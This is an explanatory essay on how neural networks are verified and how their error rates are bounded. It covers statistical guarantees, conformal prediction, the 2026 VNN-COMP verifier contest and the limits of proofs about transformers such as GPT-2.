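The task was to estimate a vehicle's distance from a lane marker. Serrano and colleagues collected 10,000 images from a driving simulator, reduced them to 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels, and trained both networks on them. They then divided the vehicle's distances and angles into 400 cells and asked whether the estimate was always within 25 centimetres of the truth:

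| Result | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 218 | 55% |
| Counterexample found | 56 | 14% |
| Unknown | 126 | 32% |

This took 208 hours, with up to five cells in progress at a time. A counterexample here is a specific distance and angle at which the estimate fails, which is more useful to an engineer than a list of altered pixels. In a second experiment, the generator could also draw gaps in the lane marker. Even with the tolerance doubled to 50 centimetres, the verifier proved the estimate accurate in only 37% of the cells and found counterexamples in 36%.

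Serrano and colleagues describe the guarantee as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", where the decoder is the generator. Suppose the network's error on generated images is at most ε, real and generated images of the same state differ by at most η, and the network's Lipschitz constant is L. The error on real images is then at most

ε + L·η

If ε is 25 centimetres and the differences between images can shift the estimate by another 10, the bound for real images is 35 centimetres. The difficulty is η, because nobody can prove how far a generator is from reality in every state without the missing formula. Engineers can only compare generated images with real ones in the cases they have recorded. Both networks also learned from the same images, so a situation missing from the data is likely to be missing from the generator too, in which case the proof will not cover it.

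Later studies use generators to prove that a system's state stays within limits, for example that a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway when a network estimates its position from camera images. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), a baseline method failed to prove this when the grid of states was coarser or the controller was slower, because its loose bounds included positions off the runway. An improved method that analyses components and time steps together proved it in both cases.

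*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) evaluates image generators by giving the network recorded camera frames and generated images of the same states, then comparing the resulting estimates. This is a better test than visual similarity because a difference that leaves the estimate unchanged is harmless, but it still tests only a sample. The paper also covers a car that must brake before it reaches an obstacle, a problem it describes as still open in September 2026.

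### Finite sets of inputs

If the set of possible inputs is small enough, a computer can prove an error bound by running the network on every input. Learned database indexes work this way. The database keeps its records in sorted order, and a small model predicts the position of each record from its key, such as a customer number. After training, the software runs the model on every stored key and saves the largest error. If that error is 50 places, the software can always find a stored record by searching 50 places on either side of the prediction. The bound needs checking again whenever someone adds records.

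Suppose a network has to find the largest of several whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can easily test the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million lists of four numbers, but there are more than 10³⁶ lists of twenty, which is too many to test.

A proof can be much shorter if it uses knowledge of how the network works. Suppose the network gives each number a weight and returns a blend dominated by the heaviest. For four numbers, one could check each pair of values to see whether the larger outweighs three copies of the smaller. That takes at most 4,096 comparisons instead of 16.8 million runs of the network.

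Gross and colleagues applied this approach to small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, in the 2024 paper *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out how the networks find the largest of several numbers, then used these explanations to prove lower limits on the networks' accuracy, with 102 proof strategies and 151 trained networks. More faithful explanations led to tighter limits. The main obstacle was small leftover errors with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst case for each one, and these allowances add up.

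A proof of accuracy over all possible inputs guarantees the share of them that the network gets right. This is stronger than an accuracy figure from a sample because it has no sampling error. But like any percentage below 100%, it does not limit how wrong the other answers are, and it counts every input equally, even those that never occur in use.

### Tasks with no reference

Many decisions people would like to delegate have none of these references. Serrano and colleagues, for example, consider it impossible to write a formal specification for recognising pedestrians. Diagnosis from a scan has the same problem. In Tiler's terms, the state is the patient's body and the observation process is the scanner. Physicists can model how the scanner turns a given body into an image, but nobody has a state space that contains every body and every form a tumour can take, with the right diagnosis for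 each.

A generator trained on past scans would not close this gap. It would need scans with known diagnoses, and those diagnoses often come from radiologists, who can be wrong or disagree. A proof could then show that the network's output matches the radiologists' labels on generated scans, but it would not rule out a mistake that the radiologists and the network share, or a failure on a rare tumour missing from the training data.

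Parts of the task may still have a correct answer to check against. If a network measures the diameter of a tumour that a radiologist has outlined, the correct diameter can be calculated from the outline, so a verifier can bound the network's error. Deciding whether the outlined area is a tumour still requires medical judgement. For such judgements, a hospital or regulator can compare the system's answers with diagnoses or outcomes established later, and estimate how often the system is right.

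## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

If the right answer becomes known only case by case, as when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis, nobody can prove an error bound for every input. A sample of checked cases can still support a guarantee about how often the system is wrong. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the true error rate as the probability that the network gets an input wrong in use, so errors on common inputs count for more than errors on rare ones.

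### Held-out tests

A held-out test uses labelled cases that played no part in training. If the cases are independent draws from the inputs the system will meet, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the sample misleads:

P(true error rate ≥ observed error rate + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Here n is the number of tests. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 1.22 percentage points for 10,000 tests. If the network gets 1% of those tests wrong, its true error rate is at most about 2.2%, with 95% confidence.

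Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, including graded scores for how serious an error is. Because it is so general, the limit it gives is loose when errors are rare. If results are simply right or wrong, an exact calculation using the binomial distribution gives a limit of about 1.2% for the same test.

The formula is simpler when no test fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure limit the rate to about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If Utah's physicians checked 300 randomly chosen renewals and found none harmful, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful renewals is below about 1%.

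Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the system meets the limit. If a company tests 20 systems whose failure rates are all just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the company may then present that one as proven.

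Reusing a test set causes the same problem. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully control the reuse. If a team uses the 10,000 cases to pick the best of 1,000 networks, it can divide the 5% risk among the networks. The margin then grows from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points, so an observed error of 1% supports an upper limit of 3.2%.

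### One failure in a billion hours

A commonly quoted limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

The requirement isn't excessive. Each aircraft has many critical systems, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

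Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One is to fix each bug as it appears and predict further improvement from the trend. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from these figures and calculated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

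Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing first finds the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each later fix removes a smaller share of the risk. A fix can also introduce a new bug.

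The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail on the same input about 3 times in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, which is far longer than anyone has tested any version.

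The calculation is valid only if failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The same concern applies to neural networks trained on the same data.

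Testing for independence doesn't help either. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

They do allow one exception, for systems that decide slowly but run quickly in tests. They assume that each test takes a tenth of a second and that the target is again one failure in a billion ten-hour missions:

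| Decisions in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |

Many decisions that people want to delegate, such as prescription renewals, are slow in this sense. But the last row requires more than 400 million test cases, and someone has to know whether each answer is right. This may be feasible when a computer can check the answers, but physicians could not check that many.

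### What prior evidence can add

Engineers seldom know nothing about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics represents what they know as a probability distribution over failure rates, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no prior knowledge. After T hours without failure, this observer's probability of a further t hours without failure is

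T / (T + t)

Without a strong prior, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. A strong prior improves these odds, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before testing.

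They doubt that experience with a development method can justify such beliefs. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability of success on the next project is 11/12.

Zhao and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that specifying a full prior distribution requires engineers to assume more than they know. When the data contain few or no failures, these extra assumptions can determine the answer. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". It then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

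Suppose the required limit is p, the engineers' confidence in the lower rate ε is θ, and the system completes n miles without failure. The least favourable prior puts probability θ at ε and the rest just above p. The resulting confidence that the system meets the limit is approximately

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Take a self-driving car that must cause at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and suppose its designers aimed for a rate 100 times lower. The formula gives these test distances for 95% confidence:

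| Prior confidence that the car meets the designers' target | Miles without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| 50% | 297 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 94% | 19 million |

The rule of three would require 300 million miles. Prior evidence therefore greatly reduces the miles needed only when the engineers are already nearly as confident as they need to be. Littlewood and Strigini's question of what could justify 90% confidence remains. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, proofs about the neural networks, and conventional verification of a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop.

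Learned systems lack one source of strong priors, which is evidence that the software may contain no faults. For a short, conventional protection program, such evidence can justify claims of very low failure rates. But *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that nobody can expect driving software to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Bensalem and colleagues conclude the same about learned models in general, since failures are too easy to find.

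An operator can also limit exposure while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of deployment relies on a conservative prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period. Safe operation in one stage then supports a larger next stage. Utah's three phases have a similar structure but no calculated probability for moving between them.

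### Conformal prediction

A user can't tell from a system's overall error rate which answers to doubt. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction.

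Suppose a network assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis. A hospital has 999 patients with confirmed diagnoses whom the developers did not use in training, and it accepts a 10% error rate. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each of the 999 patients, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability the network gave to the confirmed diagnosis. A high score means the network was badly wrong.
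2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. The position is 0.9 × (999 + 1).
3. For a new patient, return every diagnosis whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.8, the set contains every diagnosis that the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. One patient's set might contain only influenza, while another's contains influenza and pneumonia.

The proof does not depend on how the network works. Adding the new patient's score, computed for the correct but still unknown diagnosis, to the 999 others gives 1,000 scores. If the new patient is like the rest, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 1,000th. Ignoring ties, it is at or below the cut-off exactly when it is among the 900 smallest, which has probability 900/1,000.

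"Like the rest" means that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally probable, a condition called exchangeability. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but patients from a new hospital, or from the same hospital after it buys a different scanner, may not. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee depends on this condition, not on whether the model is correct.

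A poor network therefore still yields valid sets, but they are too large to be useful. If the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of about 90% of all diagnoses.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration groups. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives how coverage varies from one group of calibration patients to another. For 999 patients and a 10% error rate, the average is exactly 90%, and about 95% of groups give coverage between 88% and 92%. A hospital that calibrates once and keeps the cut-off could therefore have coverage somewhat below 90% for as long as it uses the system.

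For numerical outputs, the score can be the size of the error, |y − f(x)|, where y is the right answer. If the 900th smallest error is q, the method returns the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. The error is at most q in 90% of cases, but the method puts no limit on it in the others.

Conformal prediction, like testing, needs many cases to guarantee a low error rate. With n calibration cases, the lowest error rate it can guarantee without returning every possible answer is 1/(n + 1). A 10% rate requires at least 9 cases, and a rate of one in a billion would require almost a billion.

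### Average coverage and individual patients

If patients under 25 make up a tenth of all patients, a method can reach 90% coverage overall even if their prediction sets are always wrong, as long as everyone else's are always right. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example and observes that accurate predictions for other people are no comfort to a patient whose own prediction is wrong.

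A stronger guarantee, called conditional coverage, would give every patient at least 90% coverage, whatever their age, history and symptoms. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. When the inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible population must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that when the method chooses among fixed answers, it can meet the guarantee only by returning all of them.

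The reason is that if inputs vary continuously, the sample almost certainly contains nobody with exactly the new patient's measurements. As with the hidden spike in the tent network, the data cannot rule out that the right answer jumps at that one point. A method that must work even if it does has to allow for any answer.

Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker goal, 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Raising overall coverage to 99% achieves this, because even if all the misses (1% of the population) fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of its members. But sets with 99% coverage can be very large, and Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better if the groups can be chosen in any way.

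The practical solution is to name the groups in advance. A hospital can calibrate separately for patients under 25 and guarantee 90% for them, provided it has enough confirmed cases in that group. The guarantee does not cover groups the hospital did not name.

### Risk control and abstention

Coverage treats every miss as equally bad. Conformal risk control replaces "right or wrong" with a loss between 0 and 1 and limits its average. Suppose a network marks a tumour on a scan, and the loss is the share of the tumour it fails to mark. Engineers can make the network more cautious by lowering the score a pixel needs in order to be marked. They choose the least cautious setting for which

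(n × average loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new patient. With 999 scans and α = 10%, the average loss on the calibration scans must be at most 9.9%. The method requires exchangeable cases and a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious.

This limit is also an average, so missing 10% of tumour tissue could mean missing a tenth of every tumour or the whole tumour in one patient out of ten. If the second outcome is much worse, the loss has to reflect that, for example by counting a tumour as completely missed when less than half of it is marked.

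Someone delegating a decision usually needs a single answer, so they might let the system act only when its conformal set contains exactly one diagnosis and refer all other patients to a doctor. The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients and does not apply separately to those the system acts on. If half the patients get sets that list every diagnosis, those sets are always right, so the single diagnoses for the other half could be wrong 20% of the time and overall coverage would still be 90%.

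If a system can abstain, a guarantee about the cases it answers needs its own test. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. On 2,000 held-out cases, it answers 1,200 and gets 12 wrong. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on its error rate for answered cases, at 95% confidence. If the engineers chose the best of ten thresholds using the same cases, they should require 99.5% confidence for each threshold, which raises the bound to about 2.0%.

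Abstention fits delegation well, because an envelope already needs a rule for passing cases to a person. But someone still has to judge the 40% of cases on which the system abstains, and these are probably the harder ones. A system may also have a very low error rate only because it answers just the easy questions, so the error rate should be reported with the share of cases the system answers.

### When the data change

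All of these guarantees fail if future cases differ from the sample in ways that matter. If only the mix of inputs changes, engineers can reweight the calibration cases. For example, if 20% of the calibration patients are over 65 but 40% of new patients will be, each older patient gets a weight of 2 and each younger one 0.75. Reweighting restores the guarantee if the new mix is known and patients of the same kind still have the same chance of each diagnosis.

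A method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, published in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. After each decision, it adjusts the error rate αₜ used to choose the next cut-off:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The next set is larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, the miss rate over 10,000 decisions is certain to be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

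The method requires the right answer soon after each decision, which rules out many medical uses. Its guarantee is also weak for individuals, because a system that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time would have the same long-run miss rate.

Successive readings from one patient or machine are also a problem because they depend on one another. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that ordinary split conformal prediction can still guarantee coverage of 1 − α − η in such cases, where η is a penalty for the lack of exchangeability. For example, if the target is 90% and the penalty is 3 percentage points, coverage is at least 87%. A value for η is hard to justify before the system is in use.

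### Factual claims in generated text

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto make a language model's reply less specific rather than list acceptable replies, because there are endlessly many possible replies and a list would be useless. Their method splits a reply into separate claims, scores the model's confidence in each and deletes those that score below a cut-off. People label the claims in a set of sample replies as correct or not, and the conformal procedure uses these labels to set the cut-off.

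In tests on biographies, general questions and mathematics problems, the method could guarantee with 80% to 90% probability that everything left in a reply was correct, while keeping most of the original text. This guarantee applies to open-ended text, but even one reply in ten containing an error is too many for most delegated decisions. An empty reply also counts as correct, and deleting a true warning can make the remaining text dangerous.

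The filter's guarantee also holds only on average, so the filter may be less reliable on some topics than on others, as John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès pointed out in 2024. They noted that it can remove many accurate claims, too. Their version adapts the guarantee to the kind of question and improves the confidence scores.

### Probable outputs: sampled and proved

Sampling can also bound a network's outputs when nobody knows the right answers. An engineer runs the network on n random inputs and records the largest output, M. The rule of three then gives 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of inputs produce an output above M.

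In the tent network with the spike, 101 evenly spaced tests missed the spike. The output exceeds 1 on about 0.2% of readings, so 1,500 random readings have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. A narrower spike would be harder to find but would also affect fewer readings. Random sampling doesn't limit how high the output can go on the readings it misses, whereas the proofs by linear relaxation and branch and bound limited the output on every reading.

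Researchers can also prove bounds on a probability instead of estimating it from samples. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) assume a known probability distribution for the inputs and prove upper and lower bounds on the probability that the output is at most y, for each value y. These bounds hold with certainty if the input distribution is right.

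The method works because a ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of the input space. The tent network's output is at most y when x ≤ y/2 or x ≥ 1 − y/2. If every reading is equally likely, each condition has probability y/2, so the output is at most y with probability y, and the probability of a dose above 0.9 is exactly 10%. For larger networks, the method adds up such probabilities over all the pieces. It encloses a network with curved activation functions between two ReLU networks, and it also bounds input distributions that have complicated shapes. Using more pieces brings the upper and lower bounds as close together as desired.

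Kofnov and colleagues tested small networks trained on medical, flower and wine data, with one to three uncertain inputs. In some tests they deleted measurements and replaced each with a distribution of plausible values, as one might for a patient with a missing test result. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds ranged from less than 0.01 to 7.6 percentage points.

For comparison, they estimated the same probabilities from 100 million random samples. In one set of flower tests, the estimates fell outside the proven bounds at an average of 1,093 out of 8,000 points. Many of these errors were tiny because the bounds at those points were extremely tight, but the errors show that even a huge sample gives only an estimate.

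The number of pieces grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of uncertain inputs. TU Wien, the Vienna university where the researchers work, says the method cannot yet handle large language models, which would require an unimaginable amount of computing power.

The input distribution is often uncertain as well. Suppose each of two sensors fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 0.01% of the time, but if they share a power supply, both could fail together up to 1% of the time. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) gives a method for carrying this uncertainty through the network to compute lower and upper limits on the probability of an unsafe output. The limits hold for every input distribution and every form of dependence consistent with what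 the engineers specified.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits the error on new cases using the training data alone. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because training selects the network that fits those data well. One solution is to allow for every network that training could have selected. If a program can compress the trained network into K bits, using a code fixed in advance, there are at most 2ᴷ networks of that size. At confidence 1 − δ, the true error rate is then at most

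training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With K = 0, this is the formula for a held-out test. A network that compresses to one megabyte has K = 8 million, and with 10 million independent training examples the added term is about 53 percentage points. Reducing this term to 10 points would take about 35 training examples per bit of the compressed network.

For years, such bounds were vacuous for large models, allowing an error no better than random guessing. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous ones by training language models in a form that compresses well. Later work that year extended them to LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. In 2025, Marc Finzi and colleagues derived bounds in which the gap between error on training data and error on new data shrinks as models grow, if the training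 data grow in proportion.

These results help to explain why large models generalize beyond their training text, but they cover how well a model predicts similar text, not whether its statements are true or its decisions are right. Their bounds are also far looser than those from a held-out test. With 10,000 labelled cases, such a test can bound a model's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points of the observed rate, however many parameters the model has.

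## What verification tools can prove at the end of 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual contest between verifiers, is the broadest test of what these tools can do. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on the same problems, on rented computers of equal cost with at most one graphics processor each. The main part, the regular track, had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. Ladner and colleagues report the results.

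### Rules and results

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Within that limit, the tool has to prove that the network meets the specification or find a counterexample. Whoever proposes a problem sets its limit, which was 20 seconds for the safeNLP sentence classifiers and just under two minutes for ACAS Xu. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and giving no answer scores 0. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16.

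| Tool | Problems settled | Share | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 544 | 1,007 |

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample by gradient steps, then tries linear relaxation, and stops if neither works. It never splits a problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the benefit of a sophisticated verifier is mostly in finding proofs.

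In 2017, Reluplex needed hours or days for some of the ACAS Xu problems and ran out of time on property 7. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems, including property 7, and many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds.

Vibecheck, the surprise runner-up, came from Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak described the process in a July 2026 post, *Verifying Neural Networks with Vibe Coding*, whose title refers to letting an AI write a program from instructions in ordinary language. The tool combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver that its makers think may be new. It finished ahead of tools that research groups had developed over several years, and the organisers marked none of its answers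 in the regular track wrong.

### What the totals leave out

A tool can settle a problem by disproving the claim about the network, and more than a third of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples. One problem set concerns networks that recognise traffic signs, the best of which is right about 96% of the time on German signs. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 stability claims about these networks, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

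The totals also depend heavily on one problem set. Nearly a third of the problems come from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (the constants that training adjusts). Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share falls only from 94% to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls from 46% to 32%. The official ranking avoids this distortion by giving each of the 24 problem sets equal weight.

At least 2,000 of the 3,373 problems concern a small region around a single image or sentence, so proofs about them leave almost all other inputs uncovered.

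The 94% rate also doesn't measure a verifier's chance of settling a new problem. Some designers made their sets harder by leaving out images that a simple method could verify, while others included problems that a general-purpose verifier can settle easily. Developers can also tune their tools to the problems, which they see before submission. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 sets, and Bak helped propose three. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future contests. An engineer with an unfamiliar network and default settings should probably expect a lower success rate.

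The size of a network says little about how hard it is to verify:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| safeNLP sentences | About 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
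| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The lattice networks have many constants, but many of these are zero, and the networks have only two inputs. VGG-16, a real image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest network in the table. Its 18 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel of a photograph, and in many of them the designers chose the pixels at random. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, which is impressive engineering, but the proofs cover only selected changes to selected photographs, so they establish very little about how VGG-16 behaves on other photographs.

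The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. To make these networks verifiable, their designers used only two or three layers and replaced one of the usual components with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60% and 62% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so they would be too inaccurate for serious decisions even if every stability proof succeeded.

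*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this problem as "Verified Models Are Not Real Models." It gives an upper figure of a few million parameters for contest networks and notes that new language models can have hundreds of billions. The contest figure is too low for 2026, but the comparison still holds.

Memory is one practical obstacle. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, standard verifiers have to keep the network's constants and the coefficients of all the bounding lines on a single graphics processor. If a layer has 100,000 units and the verifier bounds each one by a linear function of 100,000 earlier quantities, it needs 10 billion coefficients. At four bytes each, these take up 40 gigabytes, but the processor that most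 contestants used has only 24. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques from the training of large models to spread the data over several processors, which allows larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Transformers are hard to verify mainly because of attention, which determines how much each word or image patch draws on the others. To score how much one word draws on another, the network computes a list of numbers from the first word (the query) and another from the second (the key), then multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

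Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by constants. Suppose a query and a key both equal x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which is never negative, but interval arithmetic treats the factors as independent and gives [−1, 1]. Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds, but it encloses a curved surface between flat ones, and the gap grows as the ranges of the factors widen.

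The next step, called softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all words)

Suppose there are two words, and each score lies between −1 and 1. Then e^(score) lies between 0.37 and 2.72, and the sum lies between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing the first interval by the second gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, but the true range is 0.12 to 0.88. The calculation allows a weight far above 1 because it treats the same score as if it could take different values in the numerator and the denominator.

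Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, recover some of the lost precision by requiring the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a verifier has found these limits for three words:

| Word | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first word gets at least 0.5 of the attention and the third at least 0.1, which leaves at most 0.4 for the second. The first word therefore always gets the most attention, by at least 0.1. Taken separately, the limits would allow the first and second words to tie at 0.5.

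Other researchers work on individual operations. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes two adjustable linear bounds for the products in attention. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) notes that ordinary zonotopes cannot describe softmax precisely. A richer kind of zonotope can, but the existing method for computing its bounds takes exponential time. The paper replaces that method with one based on Lagrangian duality, which β-CROWN also uses to add conditions to a bound.

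Most transformers also rescale each list of numbers by its own spread, dividing by another quantity that depends on the input. The contest's vision transformers replace this component with one that uses fixed constants after training. Real language models keep it, and they have dozens of layers, each of which adds its own excess to the excess from the layer before.

### How far proofs about language models reach

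The first proofs about transformers for text covered small classifiers and usually one kind of change to the input, such as replacing words with synonyms. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) extended verification to changes that lengthen or shorten the text, for the decoder-only design that chatbots use.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues know of no earlier end-to-end result as large as their own, which concerns the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. The property is that the model's predicted next word stays the same when each number representing the input text changes by at most ε.

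A radius ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn a word into its nearest neighbour, so the region around a prompt contains no other text. A proof of this kind concerns the model's numerical stability and does not cover any rewording of the prompt.

The end-to-end certificates also rest on an estimate, so "proved" is too strong a word for them. The method approximates the model's layers by a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that guarantees a large enough allowance, but it is too loose to be useful here, so they estimate the error from samples and double it. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases, 150 of them on GPT-2, and found none, which is reassuring but does not guarantee that the allowance is large enough.

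On the medium version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks found no counterexample in 90.9%. The true share of cases where the property holds lies between these figures, and the gap between them accounts for much of the loss from using a larger model. Each case took about 45 minutes.

The same study contains full proofs about GPT-2's first layer, which need no such estimate. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) that appear to detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove that each head would keep attending most to the same word. For one head, they succeeded on all 60 sentences at a radius of ε = 0.0005 and on 95% at twice that radius. For the other head, they succeeded on one sentence. Both heads had appeared to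 use the same mechanism when researchers examined one input at a time.

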